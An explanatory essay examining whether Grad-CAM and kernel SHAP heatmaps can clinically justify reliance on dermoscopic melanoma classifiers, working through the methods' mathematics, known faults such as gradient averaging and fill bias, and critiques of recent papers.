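# Whether Grad-CAM and kernel SHAP saliency maps can justify the use of dermoscopic skin-lesion classifiers

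## What does it mean to offer a heatmap as clinical justification?

A dermoscopic skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a diagnosis, usually with a probability. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled photographs, and their output comes without reasons. To supply something like a reason, researchers often compute a saliency map, which scores how much each part of the image counted towards the output, and lay it over the photograph as a coloured heatmap. Two methods for this are Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, and kernel SHAP, which hides regions of the image to work out each region's share of the output.

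When the bright area of a heatmap falls on the lesion, papers on melanoma often conclude that the network uses the features a dermatologist would use. Melanoma is the deadliest skin cancer, but a simple excision can cure it at an early stage, so a clinician who trusts a classifier for a bad reason may leave a curable cancer in place.

### What dermatologists look for

Melanomas and ordinary moles (melanocytic naevi) both grow from pigment cells called melanocytes. Since the 1980s, doctors examining lesions with the naked eye have used a mnemonic for the signs of melanoma: asymmetry, irregular border, varied colour, a diameter of 6 mm or more and, added later, evolution (recent change). *Advances in melanoma* puts the accuracy of this examination at about 65%. A single photograph doesn't show whether a lesion has changed, or its diameter unless there is a scale, which leaves only the ABC criteria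 of asymmetry, border and colour.

A dermatoscope is a lit magnifier, usually tenfold. Its polarised light makes the horny outer layer of the skin translucent, so that the pigment and vessels underneath are visible. According to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, Pehamberger's 1987 paper on pattern analysis defined criteria that dermatologists still use. Other groups later developed scoring schemes to tell melanomas from naevi, including the ABCD rule of dermoscopy and the seven-point checklist.

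These schemes count dermoscopic structures. *Melanoma Biomarkers and Their Potential Application for In Vivo Diagnostic Imaging Modalities* lists the seven on the checklist and the tissue features they correspond to, and *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* gives working definitions of several. An atypical network is a mesh of pigmented lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing. Irregular streaks are brown to black lines at the rim of the lesion, uneven in length and thickness, and they correspond to nests of melanocytes. Irregular dots and globules are sharply edged, unevenly scattered round bodies that correspond to clumps of melanocytes. The other four are a blue-whitish veil, irregular blotches, an atypical pattern of vessels, and regression structures, where the outer skin has thinned. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* puts an overall impression of chaos and asymmetry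 first among its criteria.

None of these features cleanly separates melanomas from other lesions. *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, a Brazilian series of 481 small lesions, found asymmetry in 46% of the melanomas and 44% of the other lesions, and irregular borders in about 46% and 43%. A blue-whitish veil was far more specific, but it appeared on only eight lesions, half of them melanomas. Lesions this small are hard to diagnose, and many large melanomas can be recognized without a dermatoscope.

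The signs also vary with the type of melanoma. Among the 40 melanomas in *Preoperative bimodal imaging evaluation in finding histological correlations*, an atypical network appeared in 28 of the 30 that were superficial spreading or still confined to the outer skin, but in only one of the ten nodular melanomas, all of which had a blue-white veil. Interpretation also varies between readers. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, note that dermoscopy is better than the naked eye for detecting melanoma, but can fairly be criticized as subjective and heavily influenced by the reader's experience. So "clinically relevant feature" is a loose term even when no classifier is involved.

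### How a classifier learns, and from which images

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. These sums form a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, detecting larger patterns on coarser grids. ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. It averages each map to a single number, and a final layer computes each diagnosis's score as a weighted sum of these numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

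Each training image is labelled with a diagnosis. The network is not trained to identify streaks or globules, and any pattern that predicts the label will lower its error. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training images but has no diagnostic meaning, such as a ruler that doctors placed beside suspicious lesions.

Many of these networks are trained on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes how the images were gathered over 20 years at a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* (Haque, Islam and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,705 images of naevi and 1,113 of melanomas. Pathologists confirmed the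 diagnosis for more than half of the lesions. The other diagnoses came from expert consensus, confocal microscopy or, for some naevi, follow-up that showed no change. Some lesions appear several times, at different magnifications or angles.

HAM10000 is available through the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which combines multiple image collections. In February 2018, before HAM10000 was added, the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, of which 12,893 were naevi or melanomas. ISIC also runs yearly challenges for classifiers, and *Imtidad* lists HAM10000, BCN_20000 and MSK among the datasets ISIC has released for them.

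### Three ways for a map to be good

Localisation is the overlap of a saliency map with a marked area, usually the outline of the lesion. Faithfulness is how closely the map reflects what the network computed. Plausibility is how right the map looks to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful.

A saliency map can be faithful to the network without marking the lesion or looking right to a dermatologist. Suppose a network calls a lesion melanoma because of a ruler at the edge of the photograph. A faithful map highlights the ruler. It misses the lesion and a dermatologist would call it wrong, but it is the map one would want to see because it shows what the network relied on. Suppose a second method simply highlights the darkest area in any photograph. Its map of the same prediction lands on the lesion and looks sensible, but it is false because the prediction depended on the ruler.

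Clinical justification is evidence good enough for a clinician to rely on a classifier, or on one of its predictions, for medically sound reasons. Relying on a classifier and relying on a single prediction require different evidence. A dermatologist seeing a patient wants to know whether this particular "melanoma, 93%" is based on something in the lesion that deserves a biopsy. A hospital choosing a classifier wants to know how well it will perform on the next several thousand patients. A good clinical trial could satisfy the hospital without revealing the network's reasons, and some individual predictions would still be based on medically unsound grounds. One faithful map of one sound prediction might help the dermatologist but would be of almost no use to the hospital. Papers often draw a conclusion about the model from a handful of maps, which at best are evidence about single predictions.

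### The practice in 2026

*Two-Stage Fine-Tuning of ResNet50 for High-Sensitivity Melanoma Detection on Dermoscopic Images* (Bhagat, 2026) trains a ResNet-50 to separate melanomas from benign lesions and reports an AUC of 0.956, meaning that the network ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion about 96% of the time. Bhagat writes that Grad-CAM heatmaps confirm correct localisation, and that for malignant cases they concentrate on irregular borders and colour variation. The paper shows six heatmaps from a test set of 3,826 images and does not measure their overlap with lesion outlines. For benign cases, Bhagat calls a diffuse map appropriate. Since both concentrated and diffuse maps count in the model's favour, it is hard to see what would have counted against it, other than a map that missed the lesion altogether.

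Bhagat's test set contains 1,913 melanomas, 800 more than all of HAM10000 by the count above. Yet Bhagat names HAM10000 as the only source of images and reports duplicating melanomas only in the training set. If the extra images are copies, the accuracy figures are based on far fewer lesions than they seem to be.

Haque and colleagues present a network that sorts lesions into the seven HAM10000 classes with 91% accuracy. They match its Grad-CAM maps for melanoma to the irregular borders and varied colour of the ABCD rule, and report that the network's attention was on clinically relevant features in 92.3% of correct predictions. They do not say who judged relevance, against what markings, or on how many images. The figure also excludes incorrect predictions, where a clinician most needs a warning.

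In a third case, published this month, Tera, Chinthaginjala and colleagues (2026) show a Grad-CAM map that is bright over irregular edges and dark pigment. Their paper, *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection*, calls this "strong empirical evidence" that the model focuses on relevant features. But the map explains only the first of the system's two stages, in which a ResNet-50 turns the image into numbers. In the second, three ensembles of decision trees vote on the diagnosis, using some of those numbers along with hand-designed measures of colour, shape and texture. Grad-CAM needs gradients through a neural network, so the trees have to be explained with other tools, as Tera and colleagues acknowledge in their methods. The map could be perfectly faithful to the ResNet-50 and still mislead about the diagnosis, because the trees may give little weight to what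 the ResNet-50 picked out.

Tera and colleagues also tested their heatmap. When they covered the region it highlighted most brightly, the model's confidence fell by 80 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the region matters to the output, but it doesn't show which feature of the region matters. It could be the irregular border, the darkness of the pigment or something no dermatologist would name.

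Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) argue against this practice in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a July review of 125 studies. They accept that heatmaps can show which parts of an image contributed to an output and can raise doctors' trust, but they deny that the maps prove a model clinically reliable. They warn that a map may look very convincing even when the network has learned from rulers, ink marks or hair.

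Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara (2026), in *DVM-SLC*, trained a classifier on MILK10k, which contains a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions. A dermatologist then reviewed the Grad-CAM maps for one case from each of 11 diagnoses. For the melanoma, the dermoscopic map covered only a limited part of the lesion, and the map on the clinical photograph missed the protruding parts. For a basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous skin cancer, the map on the clinical photograph missed the lesion almost entirely. The maps were generally better on dermoscopic images than on clinical photographs. With one reviewer and 11 cases, the study is too small to estimate how often the maps fail, and Çetinel and colleagues decline to treat it as evidence of general reliability. It does show that a map can look reasonable until an expert checks it against the parts of the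 lesion that matter for the diagnosis.

### The inference in four steps

Written out in full, the argument from "the heatmap lies on the lesion" to "clinicians can rely on this classifier for sound reasons" needs four claims:

1. The map is faithful to the model.
2. The marked area is the lesion.
3. What the model uses there is a clinically meaningful feature.
4. The same holds across patients and clinics.

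The first three claims are enough to justify a single prediction, provided they hold for that image. Justifying the use of the model this way takes all four. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

A person looking at a heatmap can tell only whether the marked area is the lesion, and only roughly, because a broad blur can cover the lesion and much of the skin around it. Researchers can check this more precisely by computing the heatmap's overlap score with an expert's outline of the lesion.

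Experiments on the method and the model are needed to establish whether a heatmap is faithful to the network, because visual inspection cannot. In most HAM10000 images the lesion is in the centre, and it is usually the darkest thing in the frame. A method that favoured the centre of the image, dark areas or strong edges would therefore repeatedly highlight the lesion without reflecting anything the network had learned.

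Most of the papers above go beyond their evidence in the claim about clinically meaningful features. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) had already cautioned in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* that a map on the lesion could not yet count as justification. A lesion's outline encloses more than dermoscopic structures. Tschandl and colleagues deliberately left body hair in their images, and some of it crosses the lesions. Cameras also leave traces. Lack of change during follow-up was accepted as proof of diagnosis only for naevi, and the Vienna department used particular digital systems for its follow-up programme. If one of these systems tinted its images slightly, the tint would help to predict "naevus" and would cover both the lesion and the surrounding skin. No heatmap could show whether the classifier had used that tint or a pigment network in the same place. Asymmetry is clinically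 meaningful too, but it is a property of the whole lesion, so there is no particular spot for a map to mark.

The maps in these papers come from images in the same collection that trained the model, so they do not show how the model would behave with other patients or at other clinics. HAM10000's images come from high-risk patients referred to a specialist centre in Vienna and from Queenslanders with severe chronic sun damage. Sonune and colleagues report that the public collections contain few images of dark skin. A classifier could correctly use an atypical pigment network in every one of those patients, yet rely on something else when a new dermatoscope or darker skin changes how the lines look.

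## How does Grad-CAM make its map, and what can the map show?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) builds on class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only on networks whose final layers had a particular structure. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to almost any convolutional network, without altering or retraining the network. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes very little compute.

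### From photograph to heatmap

The network first processes the photograph as usual, and Grad-CAM keeps the feature maps, or channels, of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer as a compromise because its filters respond to large, meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record where each pattern was, which later layers usually don't. The activation $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$.

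The user then picks a class $c$, say melanoma. The network computes a raw score $y^c$ for that class, which a final step, the softmax, turns into a probability. For every cell of every channel, Grad-CAM computes a gradient, the rate at which the raw score changes when the activation in that cell rises slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the score.

Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a channel, which leaves one weight per channel:

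$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero. The last operation is known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For a ResNet-50, $L^c$ is usually a grid of 7 by 7 numbers. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating smoothly between its cells, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and colours them. The enlargement produces the soft, curved edge of the bright area, so an edge that follows the border of a lesion is not evidence that the network used the border.

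### What the map leaves out

The grid is coarse. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) noted that the last convolutional layer limits Grad-CAM's resolution. In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features* (2021), Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag give a ResNet-50 images 227 pixels wide and get an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell is about 28 pixels wide, or an eighth of the photograph's width. If the photograph shows an area of skin 12 mm wide, a cell spans 1.5 mm.

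Many dermoscopic structures are smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM map. In Nunnari and colleagues' example of a melanoma, the globules, pigment network and streaks that experts marked cover 6.4% of the image, or about four of the map's 64 cells. Because three kinds of structure share that area, a single globule or streak probably fits inside one cell. One number per cell also cannot show the unevenness that makes a pigment network atypical.

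Young and colleagues ran into this problem with a naevus that all 30 of their classifiers mistook for a melanoma. The lesion contained more than one type of pigment network, which can be a marker for melanoma, so the classifiers may have relied on a clinically relevant feature. The Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion, so it could not show whether they had. Young and colleagues call the resulting explanation "clinically meaningless". Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) make a similar complaint about a newer network. In *Med-CAM*, they applied Grad-CAM to a ConvNeXt trained on HAM10000 and describe large, smooth regions that miss the fine structure of the lesion. They are promoting a rival method, but their description fits the arithmetic.

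Larger photographs make the grid somewhat finer. Nunnari and colleagues also used an older network, VGG16, on images 450 pixels wide, and they report its grid as 28 by 28 in one place and 24 by 24 in another. Taking the map from an earlier layer also gives smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got progressively worse at earlier layers, because the filters there respond only to small local patterns.

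Even a finer grid would not show which feature made a cell bright, because each cell of the map is a sum over all the channels. A cell looks the same whether the channel that made it bright responds to streaks, dark pigment or hair.

The ReLU removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to help locate the object that the class refers to, and removing it raised the share of test photographs in which the method failed to do so from about 60% to 75%. But a dermatologist deciding between melanoma and naevus needs the evidence on both sides. On the melanoma map, an area that strongly lowered the melanoma score looks the same as blank skin. So does a map cell where strong evidence for and against melanoma cancels out. Selvaraju and colleagues partly remedy this by reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map of the evidence against the class. This map shows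 the negative cells but not the cancellation within a cell.

The rescaling hides how strong the evidence was. If every value in the grid were a thousand times smaller, the heatmap would be identical, and any map with at least one positive cell has a spot of full brightness. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network labelled it an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The network gave "tiger cat" a probability below $10^{-16}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness to tampering, but a clinician might take it as a warning that a melanoma map can look convincing when the network has almost ruled out melanoma.

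This is partly because the map concerns the raw score of a single class, while the probability depends on how the scores compare. Suppose a network has one score for melanoma and one for naevus, and an area of the photograph raises both by the same amount. The melanoma map highlights that area even though it has no effect on the probability of melanoma.

### The averaging fault

So far the map has been incomplete. It can also be wrong, because of the step that averages the gradients.

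Consider a very small network whose last convolutional layer has one channel of 2 by 2 cells. A linear layer follows, working on the flattened map, which means that it gives every cell its own weight and adds up the results. The gradients are then simply those weights. Let the activations and gradients be

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

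The filter detects its pattern only in the top-left cell, where its activation is 4. The gradient there is $-1$, so the cell contributes $-1\times 4=-4$ to the score, and the other cells contribute nothing. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to $(-1+1+1+1)/4=0.5$ and gives the top-left cell a value of $0.5\times 4=+2$. After rescaling, this cell is the brightest in the map, even though it lowered the score.

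In dermoscopy, a network with separate weights for each position could plausibly learn weights that change sign across the image. Streaks lie at the rim of a lesion and most HAM10000 lesions are centred, so the network could learn to count a streak-like pattern towards melanoma at some distance from the centre and against it in the middle.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a replacement. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

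$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, HiResCAM gives the top-left cell its correct value of $-4$, so the ReLU leaves that cell blank. Draelos and Carin prove that when a single linear layer follows the convolutional layers, each cell's HiResCAM value (before the ReLU) is exactly the amount that the cell adds to the score.

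They then compared the two methods on everyday photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had altered so that the fault could occur. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every class of object. HiResCAM's did not, but the proof had already guaranteed this, so it isn't an experimental finding. Online workers who were shown pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM also overlapped the objects' outlines slightly better on the ResNet, with a mean Jaccard index (shared area divided by total area) of 0.318 against 0.291 for HiResCAM, but there was hardly any difference on the DenseNet.

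The less faithful map therefore often looked more plausible. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. Grad-CAM's errors can also make a model look worse than it is. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, when HiResCAM showed that it had used the lungs.

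Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of each photograph and checked whether Grad-CAM would highlight that part anyway. They first proved a theorem about a simple network that has random weights and cannot use the lower half of the image. Averaged over the random weights, Grad-CAM gives a positive score to any spot in the unused half that isn't black. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because with random weights the sum over channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive.

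Their experiment on a trained network is better evidence. They took a VGG16-like network, whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently set to zero every connection from the lowest nine rows to the later layers, so the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still learned to classify everyday photographs well. The right answer was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network with those connections intact.

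Taimeskhanov and colleagues then prepared 200 images, each with two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the blind part. Half were pasted together from photographs and half came from an image generator. They measured how much of a map lay in the blind part by dividing the size of the map there by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map would score 0, and a map of uniform brightness would score 0.49. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the pasted images and 0.216 on the generated ones. It favours the visible part, but it also highlights an animal that cannot have affected the prediction. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one widely accepted requirement for such methods is that a feature the model ignores should score zero.

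The cause is the same as in the 2 by 2 example. The gradients in the lowest nine rows are all zero, but Grad-CAM applies the channel's average gradient, which isn't zero, to every row. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM has passed well-known randomisation tests, so passing them does not rule out this fault.

HiResCAM scored exactly 0 in the blind part, but it also never marked some pixels that the network could use. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the photograph, although the network was blind only to the bottom 24%. Each cell of the last layer depends on a much wider area of the photograph than the patch it covers on the heatmap. In this network, the lowest connected row of cells is drawn at about pixel rows 65 to 80 but depends on pixels as far down as row 170. A bright cell on a lesion could therefore be activated by a ruler some way outside the lesion. Grad-CAM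 has the same problem because it stretches its grid over the photograph in the same way.

Some evidence also supports Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with the maps. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 would mean that the patches came in the same order in the maps and the covering test. This agreement was weak, but better than that of three earlier methods, which had correlations of 0.168 to 0.220.

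### Which dermoscopy networks are exposed

Many networks never suffer from the averaging fault, because of how they end. A standard ResNet ends in global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean, and one linear layer. The score is

$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}\Big)+b^c$$

where $w^c_k$ is the weight that training has given to channel $k$ for class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient is then

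$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so every cell of a channel has the same gradient. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. If the 2 by 2 network had this ending and a channel weight of $-4$, all four gradients would be $-1$. Grad-CAM would correctly score the top-left cell $-4$, and the ReLU would leave it blank.

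The right-hand side also does not depend on the photograph. The channel weights for melanoma are fixed after training, so every melanoma map combines the channels in the same proportions, and two lesions get different maps only because their activations differ. For these networks, the cells of the map before the ReLU add up to the score, apart from the constant, so the value of each cell is exactly its contribution to the score.

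Draelos and Carin list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, as having this ending. VGG16 instead passes its flattened feature maps through three dense layers, in which every unit connects to every input. *Explainable Deep Learning for Automated Skin Cancer Detection* is typical of the field in using InceptionV3, DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG16 as starting points for classifying skin lesions. Of these four networks in their standard forms, only VGG16 is exposed.

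A Grad-CAM map can be exact for each cell and still be inexact for each pixel. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) compares a standard DenseNet201 with a new design and finds that the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps often spread over both the lesion and the background. The paper treats this as a weakness of the DenseNet, and it may be, but a network that used only the lesion could also produce a spread-out map, because the cells are coarse and draw on wide areas. The new design receives a second image in which the lesion has already been separated from the skin, so we can't tell from its tidier maps which features it uses within the lesion.

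Researchers routinely replace a network's final layers when they adapt it to skin lesions, so readers also can't rely on the network's name to know how it ends. If researchers keep the global average pooling and add several dense layers after it, averaging the gradients is still harmless, since the score depends on each channel only through its mean. But the channel weights then vary from photograph to photograph, and the map no longer accounts exactly for the score, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If they flatten the feature maps instead, the score can depend on where a channel is active, and averaging the gradients discards that information, even in a ResNet.

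Papers don't always fully describe the layers that follow the feature maps. Young and colleagues added a pooling layer and a dense layer to an Inception network but don't specify the kind of pooling. Nunnari and colleagues gave both their ResNet-50 and their VGG16 new dense layers but don't say whether they pooled or flattened the feature maps first. Anyone who has the trained network can check Grad-CAM's map by computing HiResCAM as well. If the two maps match, averaging the gradients didn't change the map for that photograph. If they differ and a single linear layer follows the feature maps, HiResCAM shows the correct contributions. Draelos and Carin can offer no guarantee for either method when several dense layers follow a flattened map.

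## How does kernel SHAP make its map, and what can the map show?

Kernel SHAP uses only the scores that the network gives to photographs with some regions hidden. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the method therefore also works on models without gradients. Kernel SHAP could explain an entire system like Tera and colleagues', including the decision trees that Grad-CAM cannot explain.

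Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as an efficient way to estimate Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions of the photograph and the winnings are the network's score.

### Dividing the score

Take a photograph with three regions: the centre of the lesion (C), its border (B) and a dark corner of the frame (D). An imaginary network gives these melanoma scores when only some of the regions are visible:

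| Regions shown | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 |
| C and B | 0.6 |
| C and D | 0.5 |
| B and D | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.8 |

A region's measured contribution can depend on which other regions are visible. Hiding C from the full photograph lowers the score by 0.5, hiding B lowers it by 0.3 and hiding D lowers it by 0.2. These losses add up to 1.0, which is more than the whole score of 0.8. Showing each region alone gives 0.3 for C, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for D, which add up to only 0.6. Neither total comes to 0.8 because C and B reinforce each other. B adds 0.1 when C is hidden and 0.3 when C is visible. Hiding each region in turn counts that extra 0.2 twice, and showing each region alone leaves it out.

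A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it is revealed, averaged over every order in which the regions can be revealed one at a time. Three regions can be revealed in six orders. C adds 0.3 in three of them and 0.5 in the other three, so its value is 0.4. B adds 0.1 in three and 0.3 in the other three, so its value is 0.2. D always adds 0.2, so its value is also 0.2. The values now sum to 0.8.

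For $M$ regions, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, and let $|S|$ be the number of regions in it. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds to the regions in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those regions come before it.

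Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that only this formula meets. The values must add up to the whole score. Two regions that always add the same amount must get the same value, and a region that never adds anything must get zero. Under the last condition, additivity, if a system adds the scores of two networks, a region's value for the system must be the sum of its values for the networks. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula using consistency, which requires that a region's value not fall if the network changes so that the region adds at least as much as before, whichever other regions are visible.

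Additivity is the hardest of these conditions to justify. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Without additivity, or consistency in its place, one could split the score equally among all regions that ever add anything, which would give C, B and D about 0.27 each. So the finding that the centre counted twice as much as the border depends partly on a condition that few clinicians would think to ask for.

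### The regression, and why two runs differ

Kernel SHAP finds the same values by fitting a linear model. It gives each region a number and predicts the score of any set by adding up the numbers of the visible regions. The best numbers are those that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

where $s$ is the number of regions in $S$, $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of different sets of that size, and $\phi_0$ is a constant. When no region or every region is visible, the weight is infinite, so the model must match those two scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values.

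In the three-region example, all sets of one or two regions have a weight of 1/3. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 correctly predict the scores for D alone and for B and C together. They miss the other four scores by 0.1 each, so the squared errors total 0.04 before weighting. Changing C to 0.5 and B to 0.1 would double this total. Even the best linear model is wrong about most of the partly hidden photographs here, because adding a separate value for each region cannot account for two regions reinforcing each other.

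With more regions, the weights become very uneven. For ten regions, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. The heavily weighted sets show a region's effect when it is almost alone or when almost everything else is visible.

The number of sets doubles with each extra region. With 49 regions there are more than 560 trillion, and a computer that scored 1,000 photographs a second would need almost 18,000 years to go through them. Kernel SHAP therefore usually fits its model to a random sample of sets, although *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the proof of exactness assumes every set is available. Each run draws a different sample, so the values vary slightly, which is how Young and colleagues explain the small differences between two runs on the same photograph and network.

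Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, used census data to estimate the values for one prediction 250 times and found that almost all of the error was random scatter between runs. They prove for a slightly modified version of the method that halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. They also found that pairing each sampled set with the set that shows exactly the regions it hides reduces the scatter. The original method gives no guidance on how many samples are enough, but Covert and Lee provide a way to estimate the remaining uncertainty, so a paper could print a margin of error with its map.

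Pihlgren and Främling (2024) found in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the number of samples made a large difference to map quality. They explained the predictions of three networks on 1,000 everyday photographs, each divided into about 49 regions. They graded each map by covering the photograph step by step, once starting with the pixels ranked highest and once with those ranked lowest, and taking the difference in the network's average output between the two runs. With randomly drawn sets of regions, the SHAP formula's grade was 6.8% from 50 samples, 22.3% from 400 and 24.0% from 4,000 or more. At 50 samples, the linear model has about as many unknowns as network scores to fit, and averaging those scores did better, at 16.0%.

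With 400 samples, the four formulas Pihlgren and Främling compared scored between 22.3% and 24.1%, and SHAP's scored lowest. They conclude that the choice of formula matters little compared with how the photograph is divided and whether the map is smoothed. Their grading also covers pixels with a plain colour, so it shares some of the problems described below. But it gives no support to the idea that the Shapley formula makes better maps than the other three.

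### How the photograph is divided

Kernel SHAP usually uses superpixels, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels, as its regions. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, a common algorithm for making them. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the photograph, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the patches stop changing. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) lists three alternatives, including one that treats the image as a landscape and floods it from the low points.

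SLIC groups pixels by colour, so superpixel boundaries tend to follow the edge of a pigmented lesion. A kernel SHAP map, like an enlarged Grad-CAM map, can therefore trace that edge even if the network did not use it.

Smaller superpixels give a finer map but need more samples. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses about 250 superpixels per image and 5,000 samples. In a photograph of skin 12 mm wide, each superpixel would be about 0.75 mm across, half the width of the Grad-CAM cell described earlier. But 5,000 samples cannot cover even the 31,125 ways of hiding just two of the 250 superpixels.

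The division also changes the values. Imagine a network that gives a melanoma score of 0.6 when the image contains dark pigment, a ruler or both. If the lesion is one superpixel and the ruler another, each gets 0.3. If SLIC splits the lesion into two pieces, and either piece is enough to produce the score, all three superpixels get 0.2. With ten pieces, the ruler's value falls to about 0.05. The ruler fades from the map because the lesion is cut more finely, even though the network still depends on the ruler just as much. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about tabular data, where adding a duplicate of one variable changes the SHAP values of the others even when the predictions stay the same.

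### What replaces a hidden region

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so kernel SHAP has to fill each region it hides. Lundberg and Lee define the ideal score for a partly hidden photograph as the average score over all the photographs that could complete it. Nobody can compute that average for skin lesions, so kernel SHAP uses a simpler fill, such as average pixel values. This would give the ideal score if the regions were independent of each other and the network were linear, but the regions of a dermoscopic image are related and a ResNet is nonlinear.

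Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how a simple fill affects a classifier. They blacked out small square patches of everyday photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, so it seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of a photograph was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

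Jain and colleagues then made maps with LIME, an older method that also hides regions and fits a linear model, but with different weights. They repeated each map with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions. For the ResNet-50, maps made with two different colours agreed little more than random maps did. They did not test kernel SHAP, but it is unlikely to be much less sensitive to the fill colour, because it hides regions in the same way and gives mostly hidden photographs as much weight as mostly visible ones.

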